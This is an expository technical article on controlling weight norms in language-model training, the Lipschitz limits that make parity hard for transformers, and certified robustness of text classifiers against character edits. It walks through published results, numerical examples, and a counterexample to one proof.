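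The tangent update seems less useful than the rescaling. It raised the average by 0.16 points over MuonSphere but made each step about 10% slower, because the search for λ sets the singular values of a matrix to 1 several times. Multiplying the number of steps by the time per step shows that the Spectral Sphere Optimizer reaches AdamW's final loss in about 8% less time than AdamW, while Muon takes about 10% less time than AdamW. Xie and colleagues recommend MuonSphere when saving compute matters most, and expect that better code could make the full method faster.

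The activations differed far more than the scores. With AdamW, the largest activations in attention and the typical activations in the feed-forward blocks grew to about 100 times those of the spectral optimizers. Muon with weight decay achieved most of this reduction, and its activations drifted only mildly. With the fixed norm, activations stayed level throughout training. Muon still needs some control of the weights, since training became unstable when Xie and colleagues removed its weight decay.

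Two further tests made stability harder to achieve. The first used a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active for each token. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts. Here the router chose 4 of 64 experts, and a shared expert processed every token. Training goes badly if the router overloads some experts and neglects others. Training with the Spectral Sphere Optimizer gave the lowest validation loss and the most even use of experts, while routing under AdamW had frequent spikes of imbalance.

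The second test extended the 28-layer design to 200 narrow layers. AdamW had repeated loss spikes and fell further and further behind, and the Spectral Sphere Optimizer again had the lowest loss. This was training loss, so it is weaker evidence of capability than the results on held-out text.

Spectral control can also make it possible to train low-rank models, which use fewer parameters by storing each weight matrix as the product of two thinner ones. Changing one factor changes the product by at most the size of that change times the norm of the other factor, so updates can have a larger effect when the weights are large. In *Stabilizing Native Low-Rank LLM Pretraining* (2026), the norms of the weights and updates grew explosively with AdamW. With spectral constraints, a low-rank model with 454 million parameters reached the same final validation loss as an ordinary model with 780 million,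 using the same amount of training computation.

### The best radius was not the smallest

Xie and colleagues varied c and found the lowest loss at a moderate value of 2. The largest feed-forward activations rose steadily with c, and their RMS norm followed a power law. Lowering c kept activations smaller, but lowering it too far made the model worse. They attribute this to each block's output becoming too small relative to the residual stream, the running sum that the residual connections carry through the model.

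A radius of 2 is low compared with the cap of 16 that the 145-million-parameter models needed to match an ordinary model. Normalization probably explains much of the difference, although no experiment has isolated its effect. The 1.7-billion-parameter model normalizes its queries and keys to an RMS norm of 1 before learned scaling, then divides their dot products by √d. With 128 entries per query, the scores run from about −11.3 to 11.3, and a token at the top of this range gets nearly 7 billion times the attention weight of one at the bottom. With the smallest cap in the earlier models, scores can run only from −1 to 1, so the ratio is at most 7.4.

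Query-key normalization makes the query and key matrices scale-invariant, as batch normalization does for the convolutions before it, so their norms have practically no effect on how sharply the model can attend. Xie and colleagues describe query-key normalization as one of the architectural patches that developers use because they lack proper norm control, but they keep it in their main model. Their 1.7-billion-parameter results therefore do not show that a fixed spectral norm can replace it.

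### QK-Clip in Kimi K2

Kimi K2, a much larger model, uses a narrower control called QK-Clip, which acts only on attention. The model has about 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports training it with Muon and QK-Clip on 15.5 trillion tokens without a single loss spike. In an earlier run with plain Muon on a mid-sized model, attention scores quickly passed 1,000.

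After each training step, QK-Clip looks at the largest attention score, S_max, that each head has just produced. If it exceeds a threshold τ, the program multiplies that head's query and key weights by

√(τ/S_max)

Kimi K2 used τ = 100. If a head's largest score is 400, for example, the rule halves both its query and key weights, so the same query and key would then have a score of 100. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), the rule acts on heads separately to interfere as little as possible. Kimi also gives a more general form that can split the reduction unevenly between queries and keys.

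*论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025), a set of Chinese notes on the technical report, reports that 12.7% of heads exceeded the clipping threshold at least once in the first 70,000 steps. After that, every head stayed below the threshold and the clip had no further effect.

An older remedy, soft-capping, changes the scores, not the weights. It replaces a score s with c · tanh(s/c), where c is now the highest score allowed. With c = 30, a score of 100 becomes 29.9. However, the underlying dot products can keep growing. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) points out that the function is so flat at high scores that almost no gradient reaches the queries and keys. At a score of 100, only about 0.5% of the gradient remains, so training can do little to lower the score.

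QK-Clip is good evidence that a developer can limit attention scores at a very large scale without ruining a model, and the Kimi team reports that downstream performance held up. It is weaker evidence about spectral norms. It reacts to scores on the text the model has just processed, so different text could still produce higher ones, whereas a spectral limit bounds the scores for all text. If a head's inputs have an RMS norm of at most 1 and its query and key matrices have RMS-to-RMS norms of 2, no score can exceed 4√d, or about 45 for 128-entry queries. QK-Clip also does not limit the value matrices, and its threshold of 100 is high enough for one token to receive nearly all the attention.

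### How tight the control needs to be

Later work in 2026 suggests that training benefits from limiting the growth of weights, but that a fixed norm may be more than it needs. Lion, Hübler and colleagues (2026), in *Muown*, looked for the part of a matrix that makes its spectral norm grow under Muon. They split the squared norm into two factors:

‖W‖² = (length of the longest row)² · a

The factor a depends on how closely the rows align and on their relative lengths. It equals 1 if the rows are perpendicular and grows as they line up. The matrix from the opening section, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), has a squared row length of 5 and a = 1.8. Their product is 9, so the spectral norm is √9 = 3.

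In a 500-million-parameter model, the spectral norm rose along with the length of the longest row, while *a* rose briefly and then levelled off. Freezing the row lengths at their starting values removed the steady growth in the norm. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because it comes from changing the suspected cause and measuring the effect.

The Muown optimizer treats the length of each row as a separate variable, updating the lengths with Adam and the directions with Muon. It does not cap the spectral norm. The table compares its perplexity on educational web text with that of the best Muon run at each model size.

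| Parameters | Muown | Best Muon run | Weight decay in that Muon run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 14.13 | 14.37 | 0.1 |
| 1 billion | 11.90 | 12.20 | none |
| 2.7 billion | 9.57 | 9.82 | none |

A perplexity of 9.57 is about 2.5% lower than 9.82. Muown also tolerates higher learning rates. It had its best result on the 1-billion-parameter model at the highest rate tested. At that rate, Muon's perplexity was 45 with weight decay and 110 without, and AdamW's was 303. When several GPUs share the work, a training step with Muown takes practically the same time as one with Muon.

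The results in the last column make the case for weight decay less clear. At 124 million parameters, weight decay clearly helped Muon but did not significantly help Muown. The best runs at 1 and 2.7 billion parameters did not use it, though the differences at those sizes are small and come from single runs. If long rows cause the growth, there is less reason to use weight decay, which shrinks the whole matrix rather than only those rows.

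*MuonGS* (Glentis, Li and Hong, 2026) gives a different reason for controlling weights. It measures a matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. When the weights in a scale-invariant matrix are ten times larger, an update of the same size changes their direction only about a tenth as much. Growing weights can therefore slow learning even when they don't harm the activations.

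Glentis and colleagues bound how far training can move the weights relative to their size by summing the learning rate divided by the weight norm over all training steps. With a constant learning rate and no control on the norm, this sum may grow only as the logarithm of the number of steps, because the norm can grow in proportion to the number of steps. With weight decay or a fixed norm, the sum grows in proportion to the number of steps.

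Raising the learning rate hardly helps, because the weights then grow faster too. In a 160-million-parameter model trained with plain Muon, a sixteenfold increase raised the sum after 20,000 steps only from 0.165 to 0.190. The best runs with weight decay reached sums of 0.3 to 0.4 and a perplexity of about 22.0, compared with a perplexity of 22.5 for the best run without weight decay.

MuonGS removes the part of each update that points along the current weights, so every update is perpendicular to them. The norm can still grow, but slowly. Suppose a matrix starts with a Frobenius norm of 32 and each update has length 0.32. After 10,000 perpendicular updates, the norm is √(32² + 10,000 · 0.32²), or about 45, compared with 3,232 if every update had pointed along the weights.

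Glentis and colleagues compared MuonGS with MuonH, which keeps the Frobenius norm constant. MuonGS reached lower perplexity in the longer training runs of models with 160 and 400 million parameters. The researchers estimate that MuonH would need up to about 15% more tokens to match it. MuonGS also did better in a mixture-of-experts model with 1 billion parameters, 135 million of them active.

This result does not contradict the findings of Xie and colleagues, because MuonH fixes the Frobenius norm, which restricts all the singular values together, while the Spectral Sphere Optimizer fixes only the largest and lets the others grow towards it. These experiments do not compare MuonGS with the Spectral Sphere Optimizer. Glentis and colleagues also used smaller models, and they note that it is an open question how fast the norm should grow for a given training budget.

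Zhao questions a constant target on theoretical grounds. The usual derivation of the width rule assumes that the entries of a matrix are independent, which is true at the start of training. After long training, they may be correlated with one another and with the activations, and Zhao argues that either correlation invalidates the derivation. A tentative remedy is to estimate the correlation between weights during training and scale the matrix down when that correlation rises.

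### Why the whole model can still have a large bound

Even with a norm of 2 in every matrix, the model's Lipschitz bound is very large. A plain feed-forward block that has two matrices of RMS-to-RMS norm 2, with an activation function of Lipschitz constant 1 between them, has a bound of 2 × 2 = 4. The residual connection raises this to 5. With one such block in each of 28 layers, the bound is 5²⁸, or about 4 × 10¹⁹. With 200 layers it is about 6 × 10¹³⁹.

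These figures are not bounds for the models that Xie and colleagues trained. They leave out attention, which would add another factor in every layer. They are also based on a simpler feed-forward block than the models' SwiGLU block, which multiplies the outputs of two matrices entry by entry. Such a product behaves like x² and has no global bound, so the factor of 4 would hold only for inputs of limited size, if at all. The figures also leave out the embedding table and the output matrix, which the optimizer does not hold at the target norm.

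Normalization could raise or lower the true figure, because it magnifies changes to small vectors and shrinks changes to large ones. If the residual stream has an RMS norm of 10 in every layer, normalization passes only about a tenth of any small change on to the block, and the factor for each layer falls from 5 to 1.4. Over 28 layers, the factors multiply to about 12,000, which is far less than 4 × 10¹⁹ but still too large for a useful guarantee about a replaced word. A guarantee for every input would also have to cover streams with a much smaller norm.

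Changing the residual connections would reduce the bound in the illustration far more reliably. *MuCon* (Yi, 2026) describes a scheme for training deep models that divides each block's output by the number of blocks, much like the weighted averages of Newhouse and colleagues. The 28 feed-forward blocks would then have a combined bound of (1 + 4/28)²⁸, or about 42. However, Yi's optimizer clips only the singular values of each update, so it does not limit the weights.

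Activations can therefore stay steady during training even when the bound is very large. The capped 145-million-parameter model that matched an ordinary one had a calculated bound of 10²⁶⁴. In both cases, limiting the size of the activations does not limit how fast they can change as the input changes.

Xie and colleagues did not test how their models respond to changed inputs, whether edited text or perturbed embeddings. The main experiments on Muown and MuonGS measure perplexity and training behaviour, and the reported evidence for QK-Clip covers loss spikes, attention scores and ordinary performance. None of these results shows that controlling the weights makes a language model's answers more stable. The four 1.7-billion-parameter models would suit a first test, since they share an architecture and training data and differ mainly in the optimizer.

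## Parity and negation, where one symbol must change the answer

A model cannot keep its output steady and also be right when a small change to the input reverses the correct answer. Suppose two inputs are a distance d apart and their correct outputs differ by D. A function with Lipschitz constant L changes by at most L · d between them, so any function that gets both right has

L ≥ D/d

This holds for every architecture and every training method.

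Suppose a model reads "The bridge is now safe" or "The bridge is not safe" and answers whether the bridge is safe. Its score is the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". For the model to give the right answer 99% probability and the wrong one 1%, the score must be 4.6 for the first sentence and −4.6 for the second, so D is 9.2. If "now" and "not" have perpendicular embeddings with an RMS norm of 1, the sentences are 1.41 apart, measured by the largest change at any position. L must then be at least 9.2/1.41, or about 6.5.

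That is a modest requirement. With L = 6.5, each answer would even have a certificate for shifts of up to 0.71, half the distance to the other sentence. No text lies between the two, so the score can change sign there without getting any sentence wrong. However, the bound doesn't distinguish edits that change the meaning from edits that don't. It allows the score to change just as much when "currently" replaces "now", if their embeddings are equally far apart.

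The requirement is stricter if d averages over positions. In a text of 1,000 tokens, replacing one token with a perpendicular one moves the whole grid by only 0.045 in RMS norm, so L must be more than 200.

### How attention dilutes a single symbol

The parity of a string of zeros and ones is whether it contains an odd or even number of ones. Flipping any single bit always reverses the answer. Nested negation works the same way. "It is not true that it is not true that the bridge is safe" means that the bridge is safe because the number of negations is even, and adding another would reverse the meaning.

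Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that, in a transformer with softmax attention and fixed weights, replacing one of n input symbols, other than the last, changes the output at the last position by at most C/n. The constant C depends on the norms of the weight matrices and the number of layers.

The reason is that attention computes averages. Suppose every attention score lies between −A and A. A token gets the most weight when it scores A and all the others score −A:

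largest weight = exp(A) / (exp(A) + (n − 1) · exp(−A))

The tightest cap of Newhouse and colleagues limits A to 1. With A = 1, this is 45% for n = 10 and 0.73% for n = 1,000.

Let the values be numbers between −1 and 1. In the first layer, the output at some other position is m + w(v − m), where v and w are the token's value and weight, and m is the weighted average of the remaining tokens. Replacing the token changes v and w but not m, so the output moves by at most twice the largest weight. That is 0.90 for n = 10 and 0.015 for n = 1,000. (Hahn's written proof counts the change in v but not the change in w. Including both leaves the 1/n rate intact.)

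In the next layer, the replaced token's own position still has a full-sized change, but the other positions again give it a weight of order 1/n. They also average one another's changes, which are already of order 1/n. Their total change therefore still shrinks like 1/n, although the constant grows with every layer. For two layers with one head each, scores within ±1 and feed-forward blocks with a Lipschitz constant of 1, Hahn's formula limits the change to about 124,000/n times the change in the embedding. At 1,000 tokens this still allows a 124-fold increase.

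The largest possible score matters a great deal because it appears in an exponential. The table gives the largest weight one token can have.

| Largest score A | 10 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 0.73% | 0.0007% |
| 5 | 99.96% | 95.7% | 2.2% |
| 11.3 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 99.98% |

The last row matches the 1.7-billion-parameter models of Xie and colleagues, whose attention could still pick out one decisive word among a million. Parity is harder because every token is decisive and the attention weights must add up to 1.

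Hahn's result limits how confident a model can be. Two strings that differ in one bit need opposite answers, and if their logits are almost equal, the model cannot be confidently right about both. Hahn proves that the loss on parity approaches that of guessing as strings get longer. The result does not limit accuracy in the same way, because a logit of 0.000001 on the correct side of zero still gives the right answer. According to Hahn, proving equally strong limits on accuracy for softmax attention would settle a major open problem in complexity theory, but he proves such limits for a simplified attention that puts all its weight on the highest-scoring token.

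The dilution comes from averaging over a fixed number of layers. Recurrent networks avoid it because they read one symbol at a time and can store the parity so far in their internal state, which flips each time they read a 1. This works for inputs of any length.

### A transformer that gets parity right

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, chose the weights of a two-layer transformer by hand so that it recognizes parity at every length. It works as follows for an input of n tokens, k of them ones, including an extra token at position 0 where the model gives its answer:

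1. A head in the first layer gives every token equal weight, which produces the fraction k/n.
2. The feed-forward block at each position i compares i with k. It outputs 1/n if they are equal and 0 otherwise, so exactly one position is marked.
3. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and another favours even ones. Subtracting the second from the first shows whether the marked position is odd.

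For even n, the final logit is 2 · tanh(c)/n² if k is odd and minus that amount if k is even, where c is a positive number that sets how strongly the heads favour their positions. Since tanh(c) is always below 1, the logit's magnitude is at most 0.02 for n = 10 and 0.000002 for n = 1,000, which gives the right answer a probability of at most 50.5% and 50.00005% respectively. The model got every test string right at lengths of up to 1,000, but it needs precise arithmetic. In bfloat16, neighbouring numbers just above 0.5 are 0.004 apart, so 500/1,000 and 501/1,000 round to the same value.

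Layer norm can restore the confidence. Chiang and Cholak add a layer that puts the logit s and its negative into a vector whose other entries are zero. If the constant ε in layer norm is zero, the layer rescales this vector to the same size however small s is. With 18 entries, s becomes 3 or −3, depending on its sign, and a further multiplication can raise the confidence to any desired level. But layer norm without ε has no Lipschitz bound. With ε = 0.00001, a logit of 0.02 still becomes about 2.7, but one of 0.000002 becomes only 0.0006, and Hahn's limit applies again.

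Chiang and Cholak also tried to train transformers on parity, and every attempt failed. Their own solution would be hard to find by training because one weight, which computes k/n, has to equal 1. If it is 1.002, a string with 500 ones gives the same result as one with 501, so one of the two answers is wrong. As this weight varies, the loss rises and falls so rapidly that gradient descent has no useful slope to follow.

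They had more success with deciding whether a string begins with a one, a task where only the first symbol matters. Transformers learned it, but those trained on strings of length 10 did little better than chance on strings of length 1,000, because the first symbol received too little attention. Multiplying all attention scores by log n, where n is the string's length, solved this. The same change helped a system that translates English into Vietnamese. When it trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and translated longer ones, its score on BLEU, a 100-point measure of translation quality, rose from 11.4 to 12.4. The change had no significant effect when the training and test sentences had the same mix of lengths. This is some evidence that dilution of attention affects ordinary language. The remedy makes attention steeper as texts get longer, which a fixed cap on the scores would prevent.

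### Why training rarely finds such solutions

Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that this fragility affects every transformer that computes a highly sensitive function of long inputs. They use average sensitivity, which is the number of bits in a string that would each reverse the answer if flipped, averaged over all strings.

| Function | Average sensitivity, 10 bits | Average sensitivity, 1,000 bits |
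|---|---|---|
| Parity | 10 | 1,000 |
| Whether more than half the bits are ones | 2.5 | 25 |
| Whether the first bit is a one | 1 | 1 |

If S is the average sensitivity and H the number of heads, then

C · (average squared gain of the normalization layers) ≥ S/√(n log n) − H/n

where C grows with the spectral norms of the weight matrices and the size of the embeddings. For parity, the right-hand side is about 2 for n = 10 and 12 for n = 1,000, and it keeps growing. For the other two functions it does not. A transformer with caps on both its weights and its normalization gain therefore cannot give full-sized answers to parity at every length.

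This result links spectral norms to lost capability more directly than any other here, but it is very loose. C contains a factor that grows exponentially with the vectors' dimension. With 100 dimensions, two layers and a query-key matrix of norm 1, that factor alone is e⁴⁰⁰, so the inequality rules nothing out at any input length a computer could process.

Hahn and Rofin's second theorem concerns a wide transformer that computes parity with outputs of 1 and −1. If random noise of some small, fixed size is added to all its weights, the average squared change in the output rises to about 1 or more as the strings get longer, which is as bad as replacing every answer with 0. With smaller noise, the same failure appears at greater lengths. Training therefore has to set the weights extremely precisely, because a small error that is harmless on short strings ruins the answers on long ones.

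The experiments used strings of 4 to 30 bits, which transformers can learn. The loss became steadily more sensitive to noise in the weights as parity strings got longer. For less sensitive functions, the loss's sensitivity to this noise was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew with length. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, the loss fell to zero just as its sensitivity to the noise jumped. Weight decay then shrank the weights while the gain of the normalization layers grew exponentially. Image classifiers with batch normalization also show smaller weights alongside a larger gain elsewhere.

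*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) connects the problem to the feed-forward block, which must approximate a function that alternates between odd and even counts. It argues that combining more bits requires larger weight norms and a more sharply curved function.

Transformers learn parity easily if they can write down intermediate results. After each bit, the model writes the parity so far, so the next step depends only on that result and one new bit. Hahn and Rofin found that such solutions stayed robust to noise in the weights even at lengths of around 300. Each step needs only a moderate Lipschitz constant, because choosing a token turns a small difference in logits into a full-sized difference in the next input. This amplification can make generated text unstable, but here it preserves the running parity that the answer depends on.

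### Flat scores can still separate any two classes

A small Lipschitz constant does not by itself rule out parity. If the bits are written as 1 and −1, any two different strings of the same length are at least 2 apart in Euclidean distance. If the correct output is 1 for an odd number of ones and −1 for an even number, strings with opposite answers have outputs that differ by exactly 2. The ratio of output difference to input distance, D/d, is therefore never more than 1, however long the strings are, and some 1-Lipschitz function has the right value at every string. Parity is difficult for transformers because of averaging and because the right weights are hard to find.

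*Pay attention to your loss* (2021) proves a general version for two-class problems. If each class is a closed set, some 1-Lipschitz function is positive on one class and negative on the other. Texts of limited length over a finite vocabulary always meet this condition because there are finitely many.

The score can be flat because only its sign determines the class. If a line is divided into bands 0.02 wide that alternate between two classes, a zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 can cross zero at every border and classify every point inside a band correctly. But its magnitude never exceeds 0.01, so as a logit it gives the right class a probability of at most 50.25%, and no point has a certified radius above 0.01. Scaling the scores up would raise the Lipschitz constant by the same factor. A limit of 1 therefore does not reduce achievable accuracy, but it limits confidence, and language models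 train on a loss that falls as their confidence in the correct token rises.

The proof shows that a suitable function exists, but a particular kind of network may be unable to compute it. Brau and colleagues recount a 2019 result by Anil and colleagues that networks that only alternate norm-capped matrices with ReLUs cannot represent even the absolute value function at its full slope. Replacing ReLU with GroupSort, an activation function that sorts numbers within small groups, removes this restriction for networks with a single output, at least when input changes are measured by their largest entry.

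### What the approximation theorem for transformers covers

*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* extends such results to a special kind of transformer. Its attention block subtracts a weighted average from the query token x:

x − η · Σⱼ Pⱼ A yⱼ

Here the yⱼ are the context tokens, the weights Pⱼ come from a softmax over the dot products of x with A yⱼ, and η is a step size. The block uses the same matrix A for the scores and the values, so it is one step of gradient descent on a convex function. The step cannot move two queries further apart if η is at most 2 divided by the largest squared length of any A yⱼ.

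In one dimension with A = 1 and the context tokens 0, 10 and −10, the largest allowed η is 0.02. At x = 0, the rate of change is 1 minus η times the variance of the tokens, or 1 − 0.02 · 66.7 = −0.33. In ordinary attention the same variance produced a rate of 67.

The theorem covers functions that take a query and a context from a bounded region and output a single number. The function must be 1-Lipschitz in the query and C-Lipschitz in the context, for some number C. Transformers of this kind, with the same two Lipschitz limits, can approximate any such function as closely as one likes. The theorem gives no estimate of how large the network must be and does not show that training would find the weights.

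The theorem measures the distance between contexts by the Wasserstein-1 distance. For two texts of equal length, this is the smallest average distance the tokens of one must move to match those of the other. Replacing one of n tokens with another that is 1.41 away moves the context by only 1.41/n, so the output can change by at most 1.41C/n. This is the same 1/n scaling as Hahn's, but here it is an assumption about the function. For parity with outputs of 1 and −1, flipping one bit changes the output by 2, so C must be at least 14 for n = 10 and 1,414 for n = 1,000. The theorem therefore covers parity at any one length, but no single C works for all lengths. If the tokens carry no position information, parity across different lengths is not a function of the context, because 01 and 0011 have the same proportions of 0s and 1s, and so count as the same context, but have opposite parities.

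The paper also describes gaps between the theorem and practical models. The allowed step size depends on how large each layer's inputs can be, which is hard to determine. The proof builds functions by taking the larger or smaller of two outputs, which has no natural equivalent when each output is a list of numbers. A language model outputs one logit for every token in its vocabulary, so the theorem does not apply to the model as a whole.

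### From bit strings to ordinary language

The limits on parity concern inputs of unbounded length, and ordinary language may never reach the lengths where they matter. Few sentences contain more than two or three nested negations, and the next word rarely depends on every earlier one. Hahn points out that real models may have enough layers and heads for the lengths that occur in practice, and that people also struggle with deeply nested sentences. Hahn and Rofin suggest that transformers generalize well to the extent that real data have limited sensitivity, but caution that their theorems alone imply nothing about real-world generalization. Their proofs also cover encoders, in which every position can attend to every other, while most language models attend only to earlier positions.

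It is therefore a conjecture that a tight bound harms language models because language contains functions like parity. The D/d requirement for a single pair of sentences does not explain why the 10-Lipschitz model by Newhouse and colleagues predicts poorly. The bridge example needs a change of only 9.2 in the gap between two logits, far less than the 3,200 or so that the model's bound allows for a single logit. Dilution, which follows from the model's narrow range of attention scores, is a more plausible cause. One could test this by training the same model with scores multiplied by log n and checking whether it predicts better in long texts where one distant word determines the next.

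## Text classifiers certified against character edits

Typos seldom reverse the meaning of a text, so a model could ignore most of them without giving wrong answers. A Lipschitz bound on the embeddings does not guarantee that it will, because one missing letter can change several tokens. Some researchers therefore measure distance by counting edits to the text, which has produced Lipschitz certificates for small convolutional classifiers. Certificates for transformers mostly rely on random voting, which needs no limit on weight norms.

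### One missing letter, several changed tokens

Suppose someone leaves out the "d" in "The bridge is safe", and the tokenizer splits "brige" into "br" and "ige".

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct text | The | bridge | is | safe | |
| Misspelt text | The | br | ige | is | safe |

Only the first position still holds the same token, and the fifth has no counterpart in the correct text. Despite the similar spelling, the embedding of "br" may be as far from that of "bridge" as an unrelated word's. A certificate for embedding shifts of up to 0.01 doesn't cover this typo.

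The edit distance between the two texts is 1. It is also 1 between "The bridge is now safe" and "The bridge is not safe", so a classifier that labels the first sentence correctly, and is certified against one edit to it, must label the second incorrectly. Edit certificates suit tasks such as topic classification, where many words point to the same label, better than tasks where one word can decide the answer.

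### Edit distance for sequences of vectors

In *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) built a classifier called LipsLev whose Lipschitz bound uses edit distance. It treats every character as a token.

The multiplication rule requires a distance at every layer. After the embedding layer, a text is a sequence of vectors, and one can't count character edits between such sequences, so LipsLev uses the ERP distance, which Chen and Ng introduced in 2004. One inserts zero vectors into both sequences until they have the same length, then adds up the distances between the vectors at each position. The ERP distance is the smallest total that any placement of the zero vectors gives.

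In the bridge example, the best placement puts a zero vector after "bridge", opposite "ige", so the other words line up and add nothing to the total. If all the embeddings are perpendicular to each other and have an RMS norm of 1, "bridge" against "br" adds 1.41 and the zero vector against "ige" adds 1, for a total of 2.41. Without the alignment, the total would be 5.24.

The ERP distance equals the edit distance if each character is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the distance between two vectors is the largest absolute entry of their difference. Each insertion, deletion or replacement then adds exactly 1 to the ERP distance.

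### From layer constants to a number of edits

The classifier embeds each character, slides a convolution over the text, applies ReLU, adds up the results over all positions and multiplies the sum by a matrix to get a score for each class. Abad Rocamora and colleagues derive a constant for each step:

1. **Embedding.** An edit adds, removes or replaces one vector. The constant is the length of the longest embedding or the largest distance between two embeddings, whichever is greater.
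2. **Convolution.** The kernel has a separate matrix for each position in its window. As the window slides along, a changed character meets each of these matrices once, so the constant is the sum of their norms. In the Euclidean version of the method, these are spectral norms.
3. **ReLU and the sum over positions.** Neither can increase the distance, so both have a constant of 1.
4. **Scores.** For the gap between two classes, the constant is the distance between their weight vectors.

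The product G of these constants limits how much one edit can change the gap between two class scores. If the embedding constant is 1.5, the kernel has five matrices whose norms of 0.4 sum to 2, and the class weights are 1 apart, then G is 1.5 × 2 × 1 = 3. A text with a margin of 7 is then certified for two edits, because 7/3 rounds down to 2. The formula for image certificates also divides by √2, which is unnecessary here because G already applies to the gap.

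During training, LipsLev divides each layer's output by the layer's constant, which makes G at most 1. After training, one can divide the weights once instead, so the classifier runs as fast as an ordinary one.

A penalty on G worked less well. The table shows the results for the Euclidean version on held-out sentences from SST-2, a set of film-review sentences that the model must label as positive or negative.

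| Training | Accuracy | G | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 87.2% | 129 | 0% |
| Penalty of 0.01 | 81.6% | 8.8 | 0.1% |
| Penalty of 0.1 | 57.5% | 0.1 | 34.1% |
| Division by the layer constants | 66.6% | 1 | 7.2% |

The certified accuracy of 34.1% is lower than the 55.7% that a classifier would get on these sentences by always giving the same label, since no edit can change its answer. The strongest penalty produced a model close to that classifier. Dividing by the constants kept more of the model's ability to tell the classes apart, but still lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

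### A gap in the proof for insertions

The convolution constant is correct for replacements but not for insertions and deletions. An inserted character moves the later characters one place further from the earlier ones, so a window that spans the insertion can change at several positions at once. The published proof aligns the two texts separately for each position in the window, but the ERP distance requires a single alignment for all of them.

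In a small counterexample, a ten-character window adds one to the score for every "a" that does not have another "a" nine places later. This filter needs only two nonzero kernel entries, 1 and −1. With an embedding of 1 for "a" and 0 for "b", the formula gives a limit of 2 per edit. The text "ab" repeated ten times scores 10, because nine places after every "a" there is either a "b" or nothing. Inserting one "a" in the middle shifts the second half, so five of the eleven "a"s now have another "a" nine places later, and the score drops by 4 to 6.

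The bound can be repaired by matching the windows before the insertion point with their old versions counting from one end of the text, and the windows after it counting from the other end. Each kernel matrix is then applied to at most six changed characters with ten-character windows, or three with five-character windows. Multiplying G by 6 or 3 makes the one-layer bound safe, but it divides the certified distances by the same factor.

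The counterexample means that the published figures below are proven only for replacements, but it does not show that any particular text in the experiments has a false certificate.

### Accuracy and speed

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested LipsLev on four datasets. AG-News contains short news items on four topics, IMDB contains full-length film reviews, and Fake-News contains articles that the model must classify as reliable or unreliable. For each dataset, the table shows the version with the highest certified accuracy at one edit. The "robust" column comes from trying every possible single edit. All figures are percentages of the first 1,000 test texts, or of 50 articles for Fake-News.

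| Dataset | Accuracy | Robust to one edit | Certified, one edit | Certified, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.80 | 62.07 | 38.80 | 13.93 |
| SST-2 | 69.69 | 45.22 | 18.69 | 1.83 |
| IMDB | 74.57 | 67.43 | 31.37 | 5.90 |
| Fake-News | 98.00 | 92.00 | 91.33 | 75.33 |

On AG-News, 62% of the texts are both correctly classified and safe from any single character edit, but LipsLev certifies only 39%. At two edits it certifies 14%, which is less than the roughly 25% that a classifier would get by assigning every text the same topic. On SST-2, LipsLev falls below the equivalent same-label baseline even at one edit.

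Fake-News is much easier, probably because a long article contains many clues to its label. On 1,000 articles, one version of LipsLev certified 88.9% at one edit, 38.5% at four and 4.3% at ten. With the sixfold correction for insertions and deletions, the one-edit figure would fall to about 16%, which is the published figure for six edits.

Longer texts were also easier to certify within a dataset. Certified AG-News items averaged 259 characters, and the others 228. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that one character matters less to the meaning of a longer text. The model's design may also contribute. It adds up evidence over all positions without averaging, so a long text can build up a large margin while the limit on each edit's effect stays the same.

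LipsLev's main advantage is speed. The longest AG-News items have 85,686 possible single edits, and two edits allow billions of combinations. Trying all single edits took an average of 29 seconds per item, while LipsLev took about 0.01 seconds. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report timings that give speed-ups of roughly 900 to 165,000 times, or three to five orders of magnitude, although they claim four to seven.

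They also compared LipsLev with interval bound propagation, an older method that tracks the lowest and highest value each number in the network can take. It assumes a fixed text length, and if any character can change at any position, its intervals cover every possible text of that length. An adapted version avoids this by running the first layers on each edited text separately. At one edit, it certified more than LipsLev, with 33.9% on SST-2 and 61.5% on IMDB, but it took slightly longer than trying every edit, which gives the exact answer. Neither the adapted version nor trying every edit was practical at two edits.

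### Why the method does not extend to transformers

All the LipsLev models in the main experiments have one convolutional layer. Adding up to three more lowered both ordinary and certified accuracy. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suspect that the training signal weakens as it passes back through the constrained layers, and leave this as an open problem.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also name three obstacles to using the method for transformers. First, the tokenizer would need its own Lipschitz constant, which is the largest number of token edits that one character edit can cause. In the bridge example, one deletion caused two token edits, a replacement and an insertion. Second, a transformer could read characters directly, but they cite a 2021 benchmark on which transformers did poorly at classifying text character by character. Third, dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz bound.

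Replacing dot-product attention with a bounded kind would not be enough, because the existing bounds compare texts of equal length. Position information is a further problem. A convolution treats a group of characters the same way wherever it occurs, so the ERP distance can align the unchanged parts of two texts without adding to the distance. If a transformer adds a position vector to each embedding, an insertion changes the vectors of all later tokens, and the distance grows with the length of the text.

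### Voting over texts with missing words

*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) avoids all three obstacles by keeping the network's design and changing how the network is used. It uses a form of randomized smoothing, like the one for image classifiers, but deletes words instead of adding noise. Each word in each copy of the text has the same fixed probability of deletion. The classifier is RoBERTa, a 2019 transformer, fine-tuned on texts with deleted words.

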